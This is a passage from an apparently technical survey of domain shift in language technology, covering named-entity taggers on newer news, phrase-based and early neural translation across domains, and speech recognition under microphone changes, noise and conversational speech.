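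The most carefully controlled of these tests is Liu and Ritter's *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?* (2022). Nearly all the articles in the 2003 test set date from 5 to 7 December 1996. Liu and Ritter collected Reuters articles from the same three days of December 2020, split them into words with the same program, and chose enough to match the old set's length. During annotation they mixed in articles from 1996 to check that they followed the original style. Their labels for the old articles agreed with the published labels at an F1 of 95.5.

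They then trained more than 20 recognizers on the 2003 training data and tested each on both sets. The changes below are relative, so a 13.3 percent drop would lower a score of 87 to about 75.

| Recognizer | Change in F1 from 1996 to 2020 |
|---|---|
| BiLSTM-CRF (neural) | −20.3% |
| Stanford NER (CRF) | −13.3% |
| ELMo (neural, with a pretrained language model) | −5.7% |
| BERT-Large (pretrained transformer) | −2.0% |
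| RoBERTa-Large (pretrained transformer) | +0.6% |

The last three systems build on neural language models that were trained on large amounts of unannotated text before any training on marked names. Stanford NER, the only pre-neural system in the comparison, performed much worse on newer text, and the neural system in the top row declined even more. The largest transformers, a later type of neural network, showed no loss. RoBERTa's small gain means little, since Rücker and Akbik's *CleanCoNLL* later corrected 7 percent of the labels in the English CoNLL-2003 data.

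Such losses might also have occurred because researchers had been tuning their systems to the same test set for almost 20 years. To check this, Liu and Ritter divided the old articles into new training and test sets. Most recognizers then scored slightly higher, including several whose scores had dropped a lot on the 2020 articles, so overuse of the test set can't explain much of the loss. However, the test on the 2020 articles does not separate the effect of new names from that of new topics, and three days of news in the middle of a pandemic may not be typical of 2020.

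The age of the unannotated text also mattered. Liu and Ritter retrained ELMo's language model on news from 2016 to 2019 instead of a collection mostly from 2007 to 2011, but kept the same annotated training data from the 1990s. ELMo's F1 on the 2020 articles rose from 87.1 to 90.8, compared with 92.1 on the 1996 articles. Mota and Grishman (2009), in *Updating a Name Tagger Using Contemporary Unlabeled Data*, had reached a similar result with a pre-neural recognizer that learned partly from unannotated text. Updating the unannotated text was enough to maintain the recognizer's quality over time, and worked better than updating the annotated examples.

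## Phrase-based translation tested outside its training text

Fresh plain text can keep a name recognizer up to date, but a translation system also needs parallel text, the same sentences in two languages. Much of this parallel text came from parliaments that publish their debates in several languages. In *Measuring Machine Translation Errors in New Domains*, Irvine, Morgan and colleagues describe the standard practice as training on parliamentary proceedings and then translating "all sorts of new text".

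### How a phrase-based system translates

In the 2000s and early 2010s, the usual statistical translation system was phrase-based. Haddow and Koehn (2012), in *Analysing the Effect of Out-of-Domain Data on SMT Systems*, divide its training into three steps. A program first aligns the words, linking each word of a sentence to its counterparts in the translation. It then extracts pairs of word sequences that fit those links. These are the "phrases", though they need not be grammatical units. Finally it counts how often each French phrase f occurred with each English phrase e:

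P(e | f) = Count(f, e) / Count(f)

The phrase table stores all these pairs with their probabilities. Irvine and colleagues built one with 479 million entries from Canadian parliamentary debates.

To translate a sentence, the system cuts it into phrases, replaces each with an English phrase from the table, and may change their order. Koehn and Schroeder (2007), in *Experiments in Domain Adaptation for Statistical Machine Translation*, give the rule for scoring a candidate translation:

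score(e, f) = exp(Σ λᵢ hᵢ(e, f))

The components hᵢ include the logarithms of the phrase probabilities and of the language model's probability, along with terms for reordering and output length. With only one phrase probability and the language model, each with a weight λ of 1, the score is equivalent to the product of the two probabilities, as in a speech recognizer. Developers instead tune the weights to maximize BLEU on a small set of held-out sentences. A sentence has too many possible translations to score them all, so a beam search builds them piece by piece and drops the least promising.

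Irvine and colleagues gave their system, trained on parliamentary debates, a heading from a medical text, "mode et voie(s) d'administration" ("method and route(s) of administration"). The system produced "fashion and voie(s) of directors". It copied "voie(s)" because that form, with its bracketed plural, never appeared in the debates. "Mode" did appear, but never with the translation "method". "Administration" appeared with the right translation, but "directors" had a higher probability, no doubt because a "conseil d'administration" is a board of directors.

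Tuning can correct only the last of these errors. Suppose that the phrase table gives "of directors" a probability of 0.6 and "of administration" 0.15, while a language model trained on medical text gives them 0.001 and 0.003. With equal weights, "of directors" scores higher, at 0.0006 against 0.00045. Doubling the language model's weight squares its probabilities, and "of administration" then scores more than twice as high as "of directors". No choice of weights can produce "method", because the table doesn't list it as a translation of "mode".

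### From the European Parliament to news

A 2007 competition asked researchers to translate news commentary with a lot of parliamentary text and a little news. For French to English, Koehn and Schroeder had 1.26 million sentence pairs from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament debates, and 43,000 from news commentary. They compared seven ways of using them:

| Training | BLEU on news |
|---|---|
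| Europarl only | 25.1 |
| News only | 25.9 |
| Both, simply joined | 26.7 |
| Both, with a language model from news only | 27.5 |
| Both, with an interpolated language model | 27.1 |
| Both, with two separately weighted language models | 27.3 |
| Two separately weighted phrase tables | 27.6 |

A system trained on the news text outperformed one trained on about thirty times as much Europarl text. Combining the two corpora helped, but nearly all the counts then came from Europarl. Training a separate language model or phrase table on the news text kept the larger corpus from outweighing it.

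The interpolated language model predicted held-out news better than the news-only model did but led to slightly worse translations. The differences among the last four rows are small and come from one language pair, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. Koehn and Schroeder used the interpolated model in the competition because tuning took too long to repeat, and with this model they could keep the previous year's weights for most languages.

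### Four kinds of error

News commentary turns out to be an easy target for a system trained on parliamentary debates. Irvine and colleagues trained a French-English system on 8.1 million sentence pairs from the Canadian parliament and tested it on news commentary, drug guidelines, scientific abstracts and film subtitles. They sorted its wrong word choices into four types:

- **Unseen word:** the French word never occurred in training.
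- **Unseen sense:** the word occurred, but never with the translation needed here.
- **Wrong score:** the system knew the right translation but preferred another.
- **Search error:** the beam search dropped the right translation before finishing.

Search errors hardly mattered. Widening the beam from 10 to 200 candidates raised BLEU by about one point in every domain, and widening it further gained nothing. For the other three, a program aligned each French word with the reference translation and checked whether the system had produced the same English word. These are percentages of all the aligned word pairs:

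| Test text | Correct | Unseen word | Unseen sense | Wrong score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 57.4 | 5.7 | 11.0 | 25.8 |
| Medical | 56.0 | 9.3 | 16.2 | 18.6 |
| Science | 56.2 | 10.2 | 13.6 | 20.0 |
| Subtitles | 55.8 | 5.3 | 13.9 | 25.1 |

The program counts any word that differs from the reference as an error, even a good synonym, so these figures exaggerate the number of mistakes. On parliamentary text, only 67.6 percent of the pairs were "correct". A better guide to the effect of the domain is how much the translations improve when the system gets what it lacked. Irvine and colleagues therefore built a second phrase table from target text and copied parts of it into the first. The gains below are in BLEU points:

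| Test text | Parliament phrase table | Unseen words added | Unseen senses added | Scores replaced | Full mixture of both tables | Target phrase table alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 23.8 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.3 | 21.7 |
| Medical | 28.7 | +2.3 | +1.9 | +1.3 | +7.9 | 34.6 |
| Science | 26.1 | +1.6 | +1.2 | +2.6 | +6.1 | 30.7 |
| Subtitles | 15.1 | +0.9 | +1.3 | +1.3 | +3.4 | 18.5 |

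(The paper prints 22.81 as the first news score, but the percentages beside it fit 23.81.)

Irvine and colleagues conclude that unseen words and senses cause most of the loss. This conclusion fits the medical text and the subtitles better than the scientific abstracts, where replacing the scores helped most. The system had learned from parliamentary text to translate "mesures" as "actions" or "savings" when scientists meant "measurements", and "courant" as "knowledge" when they meant an electric current.

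Adding the missing words is not enough either. In the medical text, mistranslated unseen words made up 9.3 percent of the pairs. With the full mixture, the system got only about a quarter of these right. Many of the rest stayed unseen, and others became sense errors because the target text contained the word but not the translation needed.

A phrase table built from 162 million words of parliamentary debates scored 37.4 BLEU on parliamentary text and 15.1 on subtitles. A table built from 155 million French words of subtitles reached only 18.5 on subtitles, so most of the 22-point gap comes from subtitles being hard to translate, or at least hard to match to a reference. Matching the training data to the domain helped more on medical text, where a table built from 6.5 million words of medical text beat the parliamentary one by six points. All these systems already had a language model trained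 on text from the domain being tested and weights tuned on it, so a system with no adaptation would have done worse.

The news result casts doubt on much of the earlier research, which had used news as its "new" domain. Irvine and colleagues found almost no domain effect on news, and spelling differences caused part of the effect they did find. Making American, British and Canadian spellings uniform cut the effect of unseen words on news by more than half.

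### What out-of-domain text adds

Haddow and Koehn studied which parts of a translation system benefit from out-of-domain training text. They used Europarl as the out-of-domain text and tested eight language pairs on news commentary and eight on subtitles. Systems trained on in-domain text beat those trained on Europarl by an average of 1.3 BLEU points on news and 6.0 on subtitles. Adding Europarl to the in-domain text usually made the training data about ten times larger, but raised scores by only 0.5 points on news and 0.2 on subtitles.

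They then let Europarl affect one stage of training at a time. The figures show the average change from a system trained on target text alone:

| Use of Europarl | News | Subtitles |
|---|---|---|
| Word alignment only | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Alignment and phrase scores | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| Alignment and new phrase entries | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Everything | +0.5 | +0.2 |

Europarl's entries helped because they can supply translations for words that the small target corpus lacks, but its scores did harm because its counts distort the choice between translations the system already has. Consistent with this, adding Europarl improved the translation of words that occurred fewer than about 30 times in the target training text and slightly worsened that of moderately common words. Haddow and Koehn recommend using out-of-domain text mainly for rare words.

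### Detecting a new sense

A system can easily detect a word it has never seen, but it gets no warning when a familiar word has a new meaning. The French "rapport" means "report" in parliamentary text, but in scientific text it means "ratio" about twelve times as often. In *SenseSpotting*, Carpuat, Daumé and colleagues (2013) trained a classifier to find such words from French text alone, so that a developer would know which ones need new translations.

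The classifier checks for changes in how often a word occurs, which words surround it and which topics it belongs to. "Enceinte", for example, can mean "wall" or "pregnant", and a text where it appears near "bébé" probably uses the second meaning. The classifier also uses a program that chooses among a word's known translations. If the program rates them all about equally likely, none of them may fit the context.

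Carpuat and colleagues tested the classifier on words that were absent from its training data. Its F1 was 71.6 on medical text and 47.5 on science, compared with 67.1 and 39.2 for a program that labels every occurrence a new sense. On subtitles it scored 52.8, below the program's 59.4. When every word counted equally, however rare, that program scored higher in all three domains. The classifier ranks occurrences better than chance, so it could help someone decide which words to check first, but it is too unreliable to replace the check. Domain shift also affects the classifier itself, which was markedly worse at ranking occurrences in medical text and subtitles when trained on the other two domains, though not in science.

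### Choosing sentences by cross-entropy

Developers can also leave out unsuitable text before training. Moore and Lewis (2010), in *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data*, train one language model on target text and another on a random sample of a large mixed pool. They then score every sentence s in the pool:

score(s) = H_target(s) − H_pool(s)

H is the cross-entropy, the average bits per word on which perplexity is based. A low score means that the sentence is more typical of the target than of the pool. Suppose that the target is parliamentary debate, the pool is newswire, and the sentence is "We adopted the report". With made-up figures, the two models might need these numbers of bits:

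| Word | Parliament model | News model |
|---|---|---|
| We | 4 | 6 |
| adopted | 6 | 10 |
| the | 2 | 2 |
| report | 4 | 8 |
| Average | 4 | 6.5 |

"We adopted the report" scores 4 − 6.5 = −2.5, so it is a good choice. The words in "He left on Monday" are common everywhere, so it might need only 3.5 bits per word under the parliament model and 2.5 under the news model, which gives a score of +1. Earlier methods that used the target model alone would have preferred "He left on Monday".

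Moore and Lewis justify the subtraction with Bayes' rule. If part of the pool resembles the target text, the probability that s belongs to that part is proportional to P(s | target) / P(s | pool). The score is the negative logarithm of this ratio, divided by the number of words in s. Without the division, the method would mostly pick very short sentences, and Moore and Lewis found that this version did no better than random selection.

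They applied it to 3.4 billion words and punctuation marks of newswire, with Europarl as the target. A model trained on all the newswire had a perplexity of 135 on new Europarl text. Selecting text with the target model alone lowered this to 124, using 36 percent of the newswire. Selecting by the difference lowered it to 101, using less than 7 percent. Including the rest of the newswire, more than nine tenths of the total, therefore made the model worse for this purpose, at least when a single model gave every sentence equal weight.

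Moore and Lewis did not test whether translations improved. Axelrod (2015), in *Data Selection with Fewer Words*, describes an extension that scores both languages of a parallel corpus, and reports that training on the best 1 to 20 percent often gives better translations and smaller systems. But discarding parallel text also discards rare words. When Irvine and colleagues selected parliamentary sentences this way and added them to target-domain text, wrong-score errors fell by around two percentage points compared with using the full mixture, but errors from unseen words and from unseen senses each rose by one or two points. Haddow and Koehn had called all-or-nothing selection "somewhat heavy-handed" for much the same reason.

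### Comparison with the first neural systems

Neural translation replaced the phrase table and its separately weighted components with one network that generates the translation word by word. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained a system of each type on five German-English collections and tested every system on all five. In the table, "other domains" is the average BLEU over the four collections that a system was not trained on:

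| Training text | Neural, same domain | Neural, other domains | Phrase-based, same domain | Phrase-based, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 31.1 | 4.9 | 34.4 | 8.3 |
| Medical | 39.4 | 2.0 | 43.5 | 6.6 |
| Software | 42.1 | 3.5 | 39.8 | 3.8 |
| Koran | 15.9 | 0.4 | 18.8 | 2.9 |
| Subtitles | 25.9 | 8.6 | 22.1 | 12.4 |

The phrase-based and neural systems did about equally well on familiar text, but the phrase-based system was better in 17 of the 20 tests on unfamiliar text. These collections are much further apart than parliament and news, and neither type produced usable translations of most of the unfamiliar ones. A reader would have spotted the phrase-based system's failures more easily. Given the subtitle "Schaue um dich herum" ("Look around you"), the phrase-based system trained on medical text produced "Schaue by dich around". Two of the neural systems produced fluent English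 unrelated to the German. The one trained on software text gave "Switches to paused", and the one trained on the Koran gave "Take heed of your own souls".

The same contrast appeared in news translation, where Koehn and Knowles compared two systems with equal BLEU scores. The neural system correctly translated 60 percent of the words missing from its training text, compared with 53 percent for the phrase-based system. But in a sentence about police surrounding a man, the phrase-based system left the German verb "einkesselte" untranslated, while the neural system wrote that they "stabbed him".

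Phrase-based systems also made silent errors. The system trained on the Koran turned "Look around you" into "And you see". Irvine and colleagues' system translated "ce médicament" ("this medicine") as "lantus", the brand name of an insulin. Readers can spot an unseen word because the system copies it from the source, but the output usually contains no such sign of a sense error or a wrong score.

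Large language models have greatly improved translation, but they can still fail on rare terms. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues, 2026), specialists graded three 2025 models' translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen. The translations averaged 95 out of 100 on an explanatory treatise and 80 on a book of drug recipes. The recipe score was lower mostly because of two passages full of rare terms.

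## Experiments that change the microphone or add noise

Texts from two domains usually differ in many ways at once, and researchers can seldom change just one of them. Bikel and colleagues did so by removing the capital letters from news articles, but nobody can turn a parliamentary debate into a medical text and keep everything else constant. With speech, researchers can more easily change one thing at a time. They can record the same utterance with two microphones at once, so the words, speaker and pronunciation are identical in both recordings. They can also mix a quiet recording with noise at a chosen level. In both designs, the words the language model has to predict stay the same, so any extra errors must come from the change in sound.

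### One utterance, two microphones

Around 1990, Acero and Stern, in *Towards Environment-Independent Spoken Language Systems*, measured how a change of microphone affected SPHINX, the speech recognizer of Carnegie Mellon University. Each speaker used a close-talking microphone while a second one on the desk recorded the same words, along with key clicks, other people's voices and echoes. The vocabulary was 104 easily confused words, and the recognizer had no grammar to help it choose among them. Acero and Stern trained it on each microphone's recordings separately and then on both together. These are the percentages of words it recognized:

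| Training recordings | Close-talking test | Desk test |
|---|---|---|
| Close-talking | 85.3 | 18.6 |
| Desk | 36.9 | 76.5 |
| Both | 78.3 | 69.7 |

When the recognizer was trained on close-talking recordings, its accuracy was 67 points lower on the desk microphone than on the close-talking one. Training on desk recordings recovered 58 of those points, so most of the loss came from the mismatch between training and test. The mismatch reduced accuracy nearly as much in the other direction. After training on desk recordings, the recognizer correctly identified only 36.9 percent of the words from the close-talking microphone, although those recordings were clearer.

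Most of the new errors on the desk microphone came from confusing silence or noise with weak speech sounds. Training on both microphones avoided the worst failures, but results on each were about seven points worse than with training on that microphone alone.

Acero and Stern then tested the close-talking version on new paired recordings. The last two columns below show its accuracy with codeword-dependent normalization, which corrects for noise and microphone together. Each row comes from a separate set of recordings.

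| Second microphone | Close-talking | Second | Close-talking, corrected | Second, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-held (Sennheiser 518) | 87.2 | 84.5 | 82.2 | 83.3 |
| On a stand (Sennheiser ME80) | 83.7 | 71.4 | 81.5 | 80.7 |
| Desk (Crown PCC160) | 82.4 | 70.2 | 81.0 | 78.5 |
| Desk (Crown PZM6fs) | 84.8 | 41.8 | 83.3 | 73.9 |

The loss ranged from 3 points to 43, so changing the microphone can cause a small domain shift or a very large one. With the Crown PZM6fs, the correction recovered 32 of the 43 points but lowered accuracy on the familiar microphone by 1.5 points. With the hand-held microphone, where the loss was small, the correction lowered accuracy on both that microphone and the familiar one. Acero and Stern suspected that short utterances contain too little sound for good estimates. With a related method, using all 14 of a speaker's utterances instead of one at a time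 raised accuracy on the close-talking microphone from 84.8 to 85.9 percent.

### Digits at measured noise levels

Engineers measure noise by the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB), which is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of speech energy to noise energy. A recording at 30 dB sounds almost free of noise, and at 0 dB the speech and the noise have equal energy.

The usual test for small vocabularies was Aurora 2, which came from a working group of the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. It consists of spoken strings of English digits, reduced to telephone quality and mixed with eight kinds of noise. Droppo and Acero, in *Environmental Robustness*, compare a recognizer trained on clean speech with one that had multi-condition training, meaning that its training recordings included several noises at several levels. The table gives word accuracy, which is 100 percent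 minus the word error rate:

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Clean training | Multi-condition training |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 99.6 | 99.5 |
| 20 dB | 94.6 | 98.8 |
| 15 dB | 85.2 | 98.0 |
| 10 dB | 66.0 | 96.0 |
| 5 dB | 38.4 | 89.4 |
| 0 dB | 15.4 | 66.4 |
| −5 dB | 7.1 | 29.5 |

Even mild noise, at 20 dB, multiplied the clean-trained recognizer's errors by 14. Multi-condition training removed most of the errors at that level and lowered accuracy on clean speech by less than 0.2 points. Droppo and Acero call training only on quiet, close-talking recordings "a fundamental design flaw" that later corrections can hardly cover up.

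Four of the noises (restaurant, street, airport and train station) occur only in the test data. Between 0 and 20 dB, the multi-condition recognizer averaged 89.8 percent on these and 91.4 percent on the four it had trained on. The clean-trained recognizer also did worse on the four test-only noises, by nearly six points, so the multi-condition recognizer's small gap may not be due to unfamiliarity. But this is an easy test of new noises, because their average spectra are similar to those of the training noises, as Droppo and Acero (2005) point out in *Maximum Mutual Information SPLICE Transform for Seen and Unseen Conditions*.

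### Newspaper sentences in noise

Hirsch (2001), in *Experimental Framework for the Performance Evaluation of Speech Recognition Front-ends*, designed a harder version, later called Aurora 4, from sentences read aloud from the Wall Street Journal, with a 5,000-word vocabulary. It combines microphone changes with added noise. Each sentence was recorded with a close-talking microphone and with another microphone, and Hirsch added six noises to both recordings at signal-to-noise ratios of 5 to 15 dB. In the multi-condition training set, half the recordings came from other microphones, and three quarters had noise added at 10 to 20 dB.

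The word error rates below come from *Aurora Evaluations*, the results page of ISIP, a speech laboratory at Mississippi State University. The rows with noise show averages over the six noises.

| Test recordings | Clean training | Multi-condition training |
|---|---|---|
| Close-talking, no added noise | 14.0 | 19.2 |
| Close-talking, with noise | 57.8 | 30.5 |
| Other microphones, no added noise | 52.7 | 45.0 |
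| Other microphones, with noise | 73.1 | 47.5 |

Multi-condition training nearly halved the errors in noise, but with this larger vocabulary it made results on clean speech five points worse. It helped much less with the other microphones, even though half its training recordings came from such microphones. One likely reason is that one of the three test microphones was a telephone handset, which removes the higher frequencies altogether.

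When ISIP removed the upper half of the frequency range from all the training and test recordings, leaving only telephone bandwidth, the error rate of the recognizer trained on clean speech fell from 52.7 to 37.4 percent on the other microphones. It presumably improved because it no longer relied on frequencies that the handset lacked. On the close-talking microphone, the same change raised the error rate from 14.0 to 16.2 percent.

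These figures also depend on trimming the pauses around each sentence. The clean-trained recognizer's average error rate in noise was 68.7 percent with the pauses left in and 57.8 percent with them trimmed. A recognizer can misrecognize noise in a pause as words, much as SPHINX confused silence with weak speech sounds.

### What a channel and a noise do to speech

The channel is everything that filters the speech on its way to the recognizer, such as the microphone or a telephone line. It multiplies the speech power at each frequency by some factor, and background noise then adds power of its own. With X for the speech, H for the channel, N for the noise and Y for the result, the power in one frequency band is

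|Y|² ≈ |X|² × |H|² + |N|²

The equation is approximate because the speech and noise waves can reinforce or cancel each other for a moment. Recognizers work with logarithms of power. If the lower-case letters stand for the logarithms of the four quantities, the equation becomes

y = x + h + ln(1 + exp(n − x − h))

Without noise the last term disappears, leaving y = x + h. The channel then adds the same constant h to every frame, and a program can subtract it. Noise has a different effect on loud and quiet frames. Suppose that the speech in one band varies between 30 and 60 dB, the channel removes 10 dB, and the noise is steady at 50 dB:

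| Speech alone | Channel only | Noise only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 40 | 30 | 50.4 | 50.0 |
| 50 | 40 | 53.0 | 50.4 |
| 60 | 50 | 60.4 | 53.0 |

The channel shifts the whole range down but leaves its width at 30 dB. Noise alone fills in the quiet parts, so the band varies only from about 50 to 60 dB. With both, only 3 dB of variation remains, because the channel pushes more of the speech below the noise.

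Because of this interaction, Acero and Stern corrected for noise and channel together. Correcting only for the channel raised SPHINX's accuracy on the desk microphone from 18.6 to 38.3 percent, and their best noise-subtraction method alone raised it to 64.8 percent. Applying the two corrections one after the other gave no further improvement. Codeword-dependent normalization, which estimates noise and channel at once, reached 74.9 percent, almost as high as SPHINX's accuracy when trained on the desk microphone.

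### Corrections that assume little

Cepstral mean normalization assumes only that the channel stays constant during an utterance. The cepstrum is a short list of numbers, often 13, that a program calculates from the logarithms of the power in each band. A constant in the logarithms becomes a constant in the cepstrum, so the program subtracts the average over all T frames of the utterance:

x̂ₜ = xₜ − (1/T) Σ xₜ

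The same subtraction can be done with the decibel values in the table. The speech alone averages 45, and subtracting that leaves −15, −5, 5 and 15. The "channel only" values average 35 and leave the same four numbers, so the subtraction has removed the channel's effect. The "noise only" values leave −3.4, −3.1, −0.5 and 6.9, which are centred on zero but still closer together than those for the speech alone.

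The method needs about four seconds of speech. If an utterance were only a long "s", the average would equal the sound itself, and subtracting it would leave nothing to recognize. The method also fails when echoes last longer than a frame, because sound from one frame spills into later ones. An earlier textbook chapter, also called *Environmental Robustness*, reports that echoes in offices often last over 100 milliseconds, several times the length of a frame.

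RASTA filtering doesn't need the whole utterance. It assumes that the channel changes more slowly than speech does, and it removes slow changes as the frames arrive. Liu, Stern and colleagues, in *Efficient Cepstral Normalization for Robust Speech Recognition*, give one version of the filter:

y[n] = x[n] − x[n−1] + 0.97 × y[n−1]

Here x[n] is the feature in frame n before filtering and y[n] is the feature after it. If the channel adds a constant to every frame, subtracting the previous frame cancels it. Any offset left over from the start shrinks by 3 percent per frame and halves in about a quarter of a second. In their tests on Journal sentences, RASTA helped only modestly with unfamiliar microphones and did some harm on the familiar one, while mean normalization helped much more without that harm. They couldn't explain the difference, and another laboratory had found the two methods about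 equally good.

Neither method models noise, but both require almost no computation, and *Signal Processing for Robust Speech Recognition* recommends this type of filtering for all systems.

### Corrections learned from paired recordings

A program can also learn corrections from paired recordings. For each kind of frame, it averages the difference between the two versions, then adds that average to similar new frames from the second microphone. This method doesn't require a theory of how the distortion arose, but it does require paired recordings from conditions like those in which people will use the recognizer.

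Liu, Stern and colleagues report in *Environment Normalization for Robust Speech Recognition Using Direct Cepstral Comparison* an error rate of 8.1 percent on the training microphone and 38.5 percent on a range of other microphones. Mean normalization and two kinds of learned correction together reduced the error rate on the other microphones to 12.8 percent. The paired recordings used to get that result included the test microphones.

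Such a correction can make recognition worse in conditions missing from the paired recordings. Droppo, Deng and Acero (2001), in *Evaluation of the SPLICE Algorithm on the Aurora2 Database*, learned corrections from clean and noisy versions of the same digits and applied them to a recognizer with multi-condition training. Errors fell by 23 percent on the four noises in the paired data but rose by 31 percent on the other four. Over the whole test, the gains and losses cancelled out. Later training methods slightly reduced errors on the unseen noises too during the first few rounds, but further training made recognition in those noises worse.

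### Corrections that model the noise

Codeword-dependent normalization doesn't need paired recordings. It assumes that an unknown constant channel and unknown steady noise have distorted the speech as the equation above describes. It also uses a codebook, a set of typical frames (codewords) from the training microphone. The program guesses the channel and the noise, corrects the utterance accordingly, and measures how far the corrected frames lie from the codewords. It adjusts the guess until the fit stops improving, then calculates a correction for each frame. The method needs only one utterance, which is useful when a speaker has just picked up an unfamiliar microphone.

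Other methods leave the speech alone and change the acoustic model. The most direct way would be to take a sample of the noise from each new utterance, mix it into all the clean training recordings and train a new recognizer. Since that is far too slow for a large system, parallel model combination estimates what the retrained model would look like. Later recognizers described each HMM state by bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions of the features, each with a mean and a variance, instead of a table of 256 symbols. The program converts these means and variances from logarithms back to power, where speech and noise simply add up:

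mean(Y) = mean(X) + mean(N)

variance(Y) = variance(X) + variance(N)

The method then converts the sums back to cepstra. It requires a model of the noise as well as the complete model of clean speech. It also treats the combined distribution as Gaussian after the conversion, which is not quite true.

The vector Taylor series method starts from the same two models but avoids the conversion to power. It replaces the curve in the distortion equation with a straight line near the average speech and noise levels, μₓ and μₙ. For one band, leaving out the channel, the line is

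y ≈ μᵧ + G × (x − μₓ) + (1 − G) × (n − μₙ)

where μᵧ is the value of the curve at those averages and G is the speech's share of the total power. Suppose that both speech and noise average 50 dB, with standard deviations of 8 and 2 dB. The combined average is 53 dB and G is 0.5. The new variance is 0.5² × 8² + 0.5² × 2² = 17, so the standard deviation is about 4 dB. The adapted model therefore expects a higher level and about half as much variation as the clean one.

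In *HMM Adaptation Using Vector Taylor Series for Noisy Speech Recognition*, Acero, Deng and colleagues aimed to match the performance of a recognizer trained on the noisy speech. On Aurora 2, Droppo and Acero's version removed 73 percent of the clean-trained recognizer's errors between 0 and 20 dB, leaving an error rate of about 11 percent, compared with 10 percent for multi-condition training. In their test, the program had samples of each noise from the start and end of the recordings. The method suits steady noise such as a car engine, but not a slamming door or a second voice, because a sample of those sounds from one moment is little help in predicting the next.

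### Mismatch and lost information

Training on noisy speech removes the mismatch, but it can't restore what the noise has covered. In the decibel table, speech at 30 and 40 dB becomes 50.0 and 50.4 dB once the noise is added. If the noise varies by 2 dB from frame to frame, no recognizer can reliably distinguish those two levels using that band alone.

In the Carnegie Mellon experiments, SPHINX lost 67 points on the desk microphone, and training on desk recordings recovered 58. The remaining 9 are a rough estimate of the loss due to information that the microphone and the room destroyed. On Aurora 2 at 0 dB, a recognizer trained on clean speech lost 84 points, and multi-condition training recovered 51. Some of the other 33 were still due to mismatch, because the training recordings contained nothing noisier than 5 dB, as Droppo, Acero and Deng (2002) note in *Uncertainty Decoding with SPLICE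 for Noise Robust Speech Recognition*.

A recognizer trained on noisy speech may also fail to use all the information that the noise leaves intact. *Environmental robustness*, a lecture by Renals (2009), gives an average error rate of 9.9 percent for multi-condition training on Aurora 2. Normalizing the mean and variance of the features reduced the rate to 7.0 percent. Adding the vector Taylor series method reduced it to 6.2 percent, the best result at the time, so more than a third of the errors that remained after multi-condition training were avoidable.

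Another experiment tested how much harm comes from treating damaged features as reliable. Droppo, Acero and Deng left the noisy features unchanged but gave a recognizer trained on clean speech the true size of the error in each one, calculated from the clean recordings. The recognizer added the squared error to the variance of each Gaussian, so badly damaged features had little influence on its choice. Accuracy rose from 63.7 to 85.9 percent on the test set with the four training noises. A real system has to estimate the errors. When the program did so, the gain over its best noise correction alone was smaller, from 88.2 to 90.6 percent.

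### Voices raised over noise

Mixing noise into quiet recordings is a reasonable way to compare methods, because their ranking can carry over to speech recorded in real noise even if the error rates do not. Droppo and Acero report that methods which did well on Aurora 2 also tended to do well on Aurora 3, a companion test that uses digits spoken in real cars in four other European languages.

In loud surroundings, people talk louder, often at a higher pitch, and the balance of frequencies in their speech shifts. The mixed recordings lack this change, called the Lombard effect. The speakers in Aurora 2 never heard the subway or restaurant noise that the program added later. Paired microphones can't measure the effect either, because both record the same voice. In a real restaurant, a raised voice would improve the signal-to-noise ratio but sound less like the training speech, so a recognizer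 could do better or worse than its Aurora score at the same level of background noise.

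## Experiments that compare read and conversational speech

People speak differently in conversation than when they read aloud, as they also do in a loud room, and paired microphones can't measure either change. To measure the effect of conversation, an experimenter has to get the same person to say the same words both in conversation and reading aloud. SRI International, a research institute in California, ran two such experiments in the 1990s, after recognizers that performed well on read sentences had done much worse on spontaneous speech.

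### From naval commands to telephone calls

The US Defense Department paid for a series of public test collections, each harder for recognizers than the last. For Resource Management, people read aloud naval commands and questions with a 1,000-word vocabulary, such as "List all cruisers and their fleet identifications". For the Airline Travel Information System (ATIS), they made up their own spoken questions about air travel. *Spontaneous Speech Effects In Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition Applications* (Butzberger, Murveit and colleagues) gives typical word error rates of about 5 percent for the naval sentences and more than 10 percent for the travel questions, though the two tasks had comparable perplexity.

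The naval recordings were unusually clean because their collectors had removed every sentence with a hesitation or a self-correction. The travel questions lasted more than twice as long on average and contained "um", restarts and the rustling of paper. In 148 particularly difficult questions, Butzberger and colleagues traced 30 percent of the errors to unclear or unusual articulation, 20 percent to "um", "uh" and breaths, and 20 percent to unknown words or poor language model probabilities.

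By the mid-1990s, recognizers with vocabularies of more than 60,000 words could transcribe dictation, such as newspaper sentences read aloud, with error rates of 10 percent or less, so vocabulary size was not the main obstacle to recognizing conversation. On Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations, the first error rates were above 70 percent, as Zeppenfeld, Finke and colleagues report in *Recognition of Conversational Telephone Speech Using the Janus Speech Engine*.

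### Switchboard and the official tests

Texas Instruments collected Switchboard in the early 1990s using a computer instead of an experimenter. The user's manual, the Linguistic Data Consortium's *SWITCHBOARD*, describes a typical call. A volunteer dialled a free number, entered an identification number and heard one of 70 topics, such as what kind of fishing the other person enjoyed. The computer then found and rang someone who was free at that hour and had agreed to discuss the same topic. The two could chat unrecorded until the first caller pressed 1. The system stored each side of the call separately. Most callers received $5.

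The resulting corpus had about 2,430 conversations, averaging six minutes, from more than 500 people. About nine in ten speakers had a college education. Court reporters and temporary staff typed the transcripts, and their mistakes affected training. ISIP later lowered word error rate by about two points by adapting acoustic models to corrected transcripts.

The US standards institute, NIST, ran the official evaluations. It gave every research group the same new recordings and used one program to score their output against reference transcripts. After a trial in late 1994, the first full test took place in April 1995. The groups' error rates averaged 52 percent, and ISIP reports 43 percent for the best system. In the fall of 1997, six groups had error rates of 35 to 43 percent on new Switchboard calls and 54 to 58 percent on CallHome, a collection of calls between friends and relatives.

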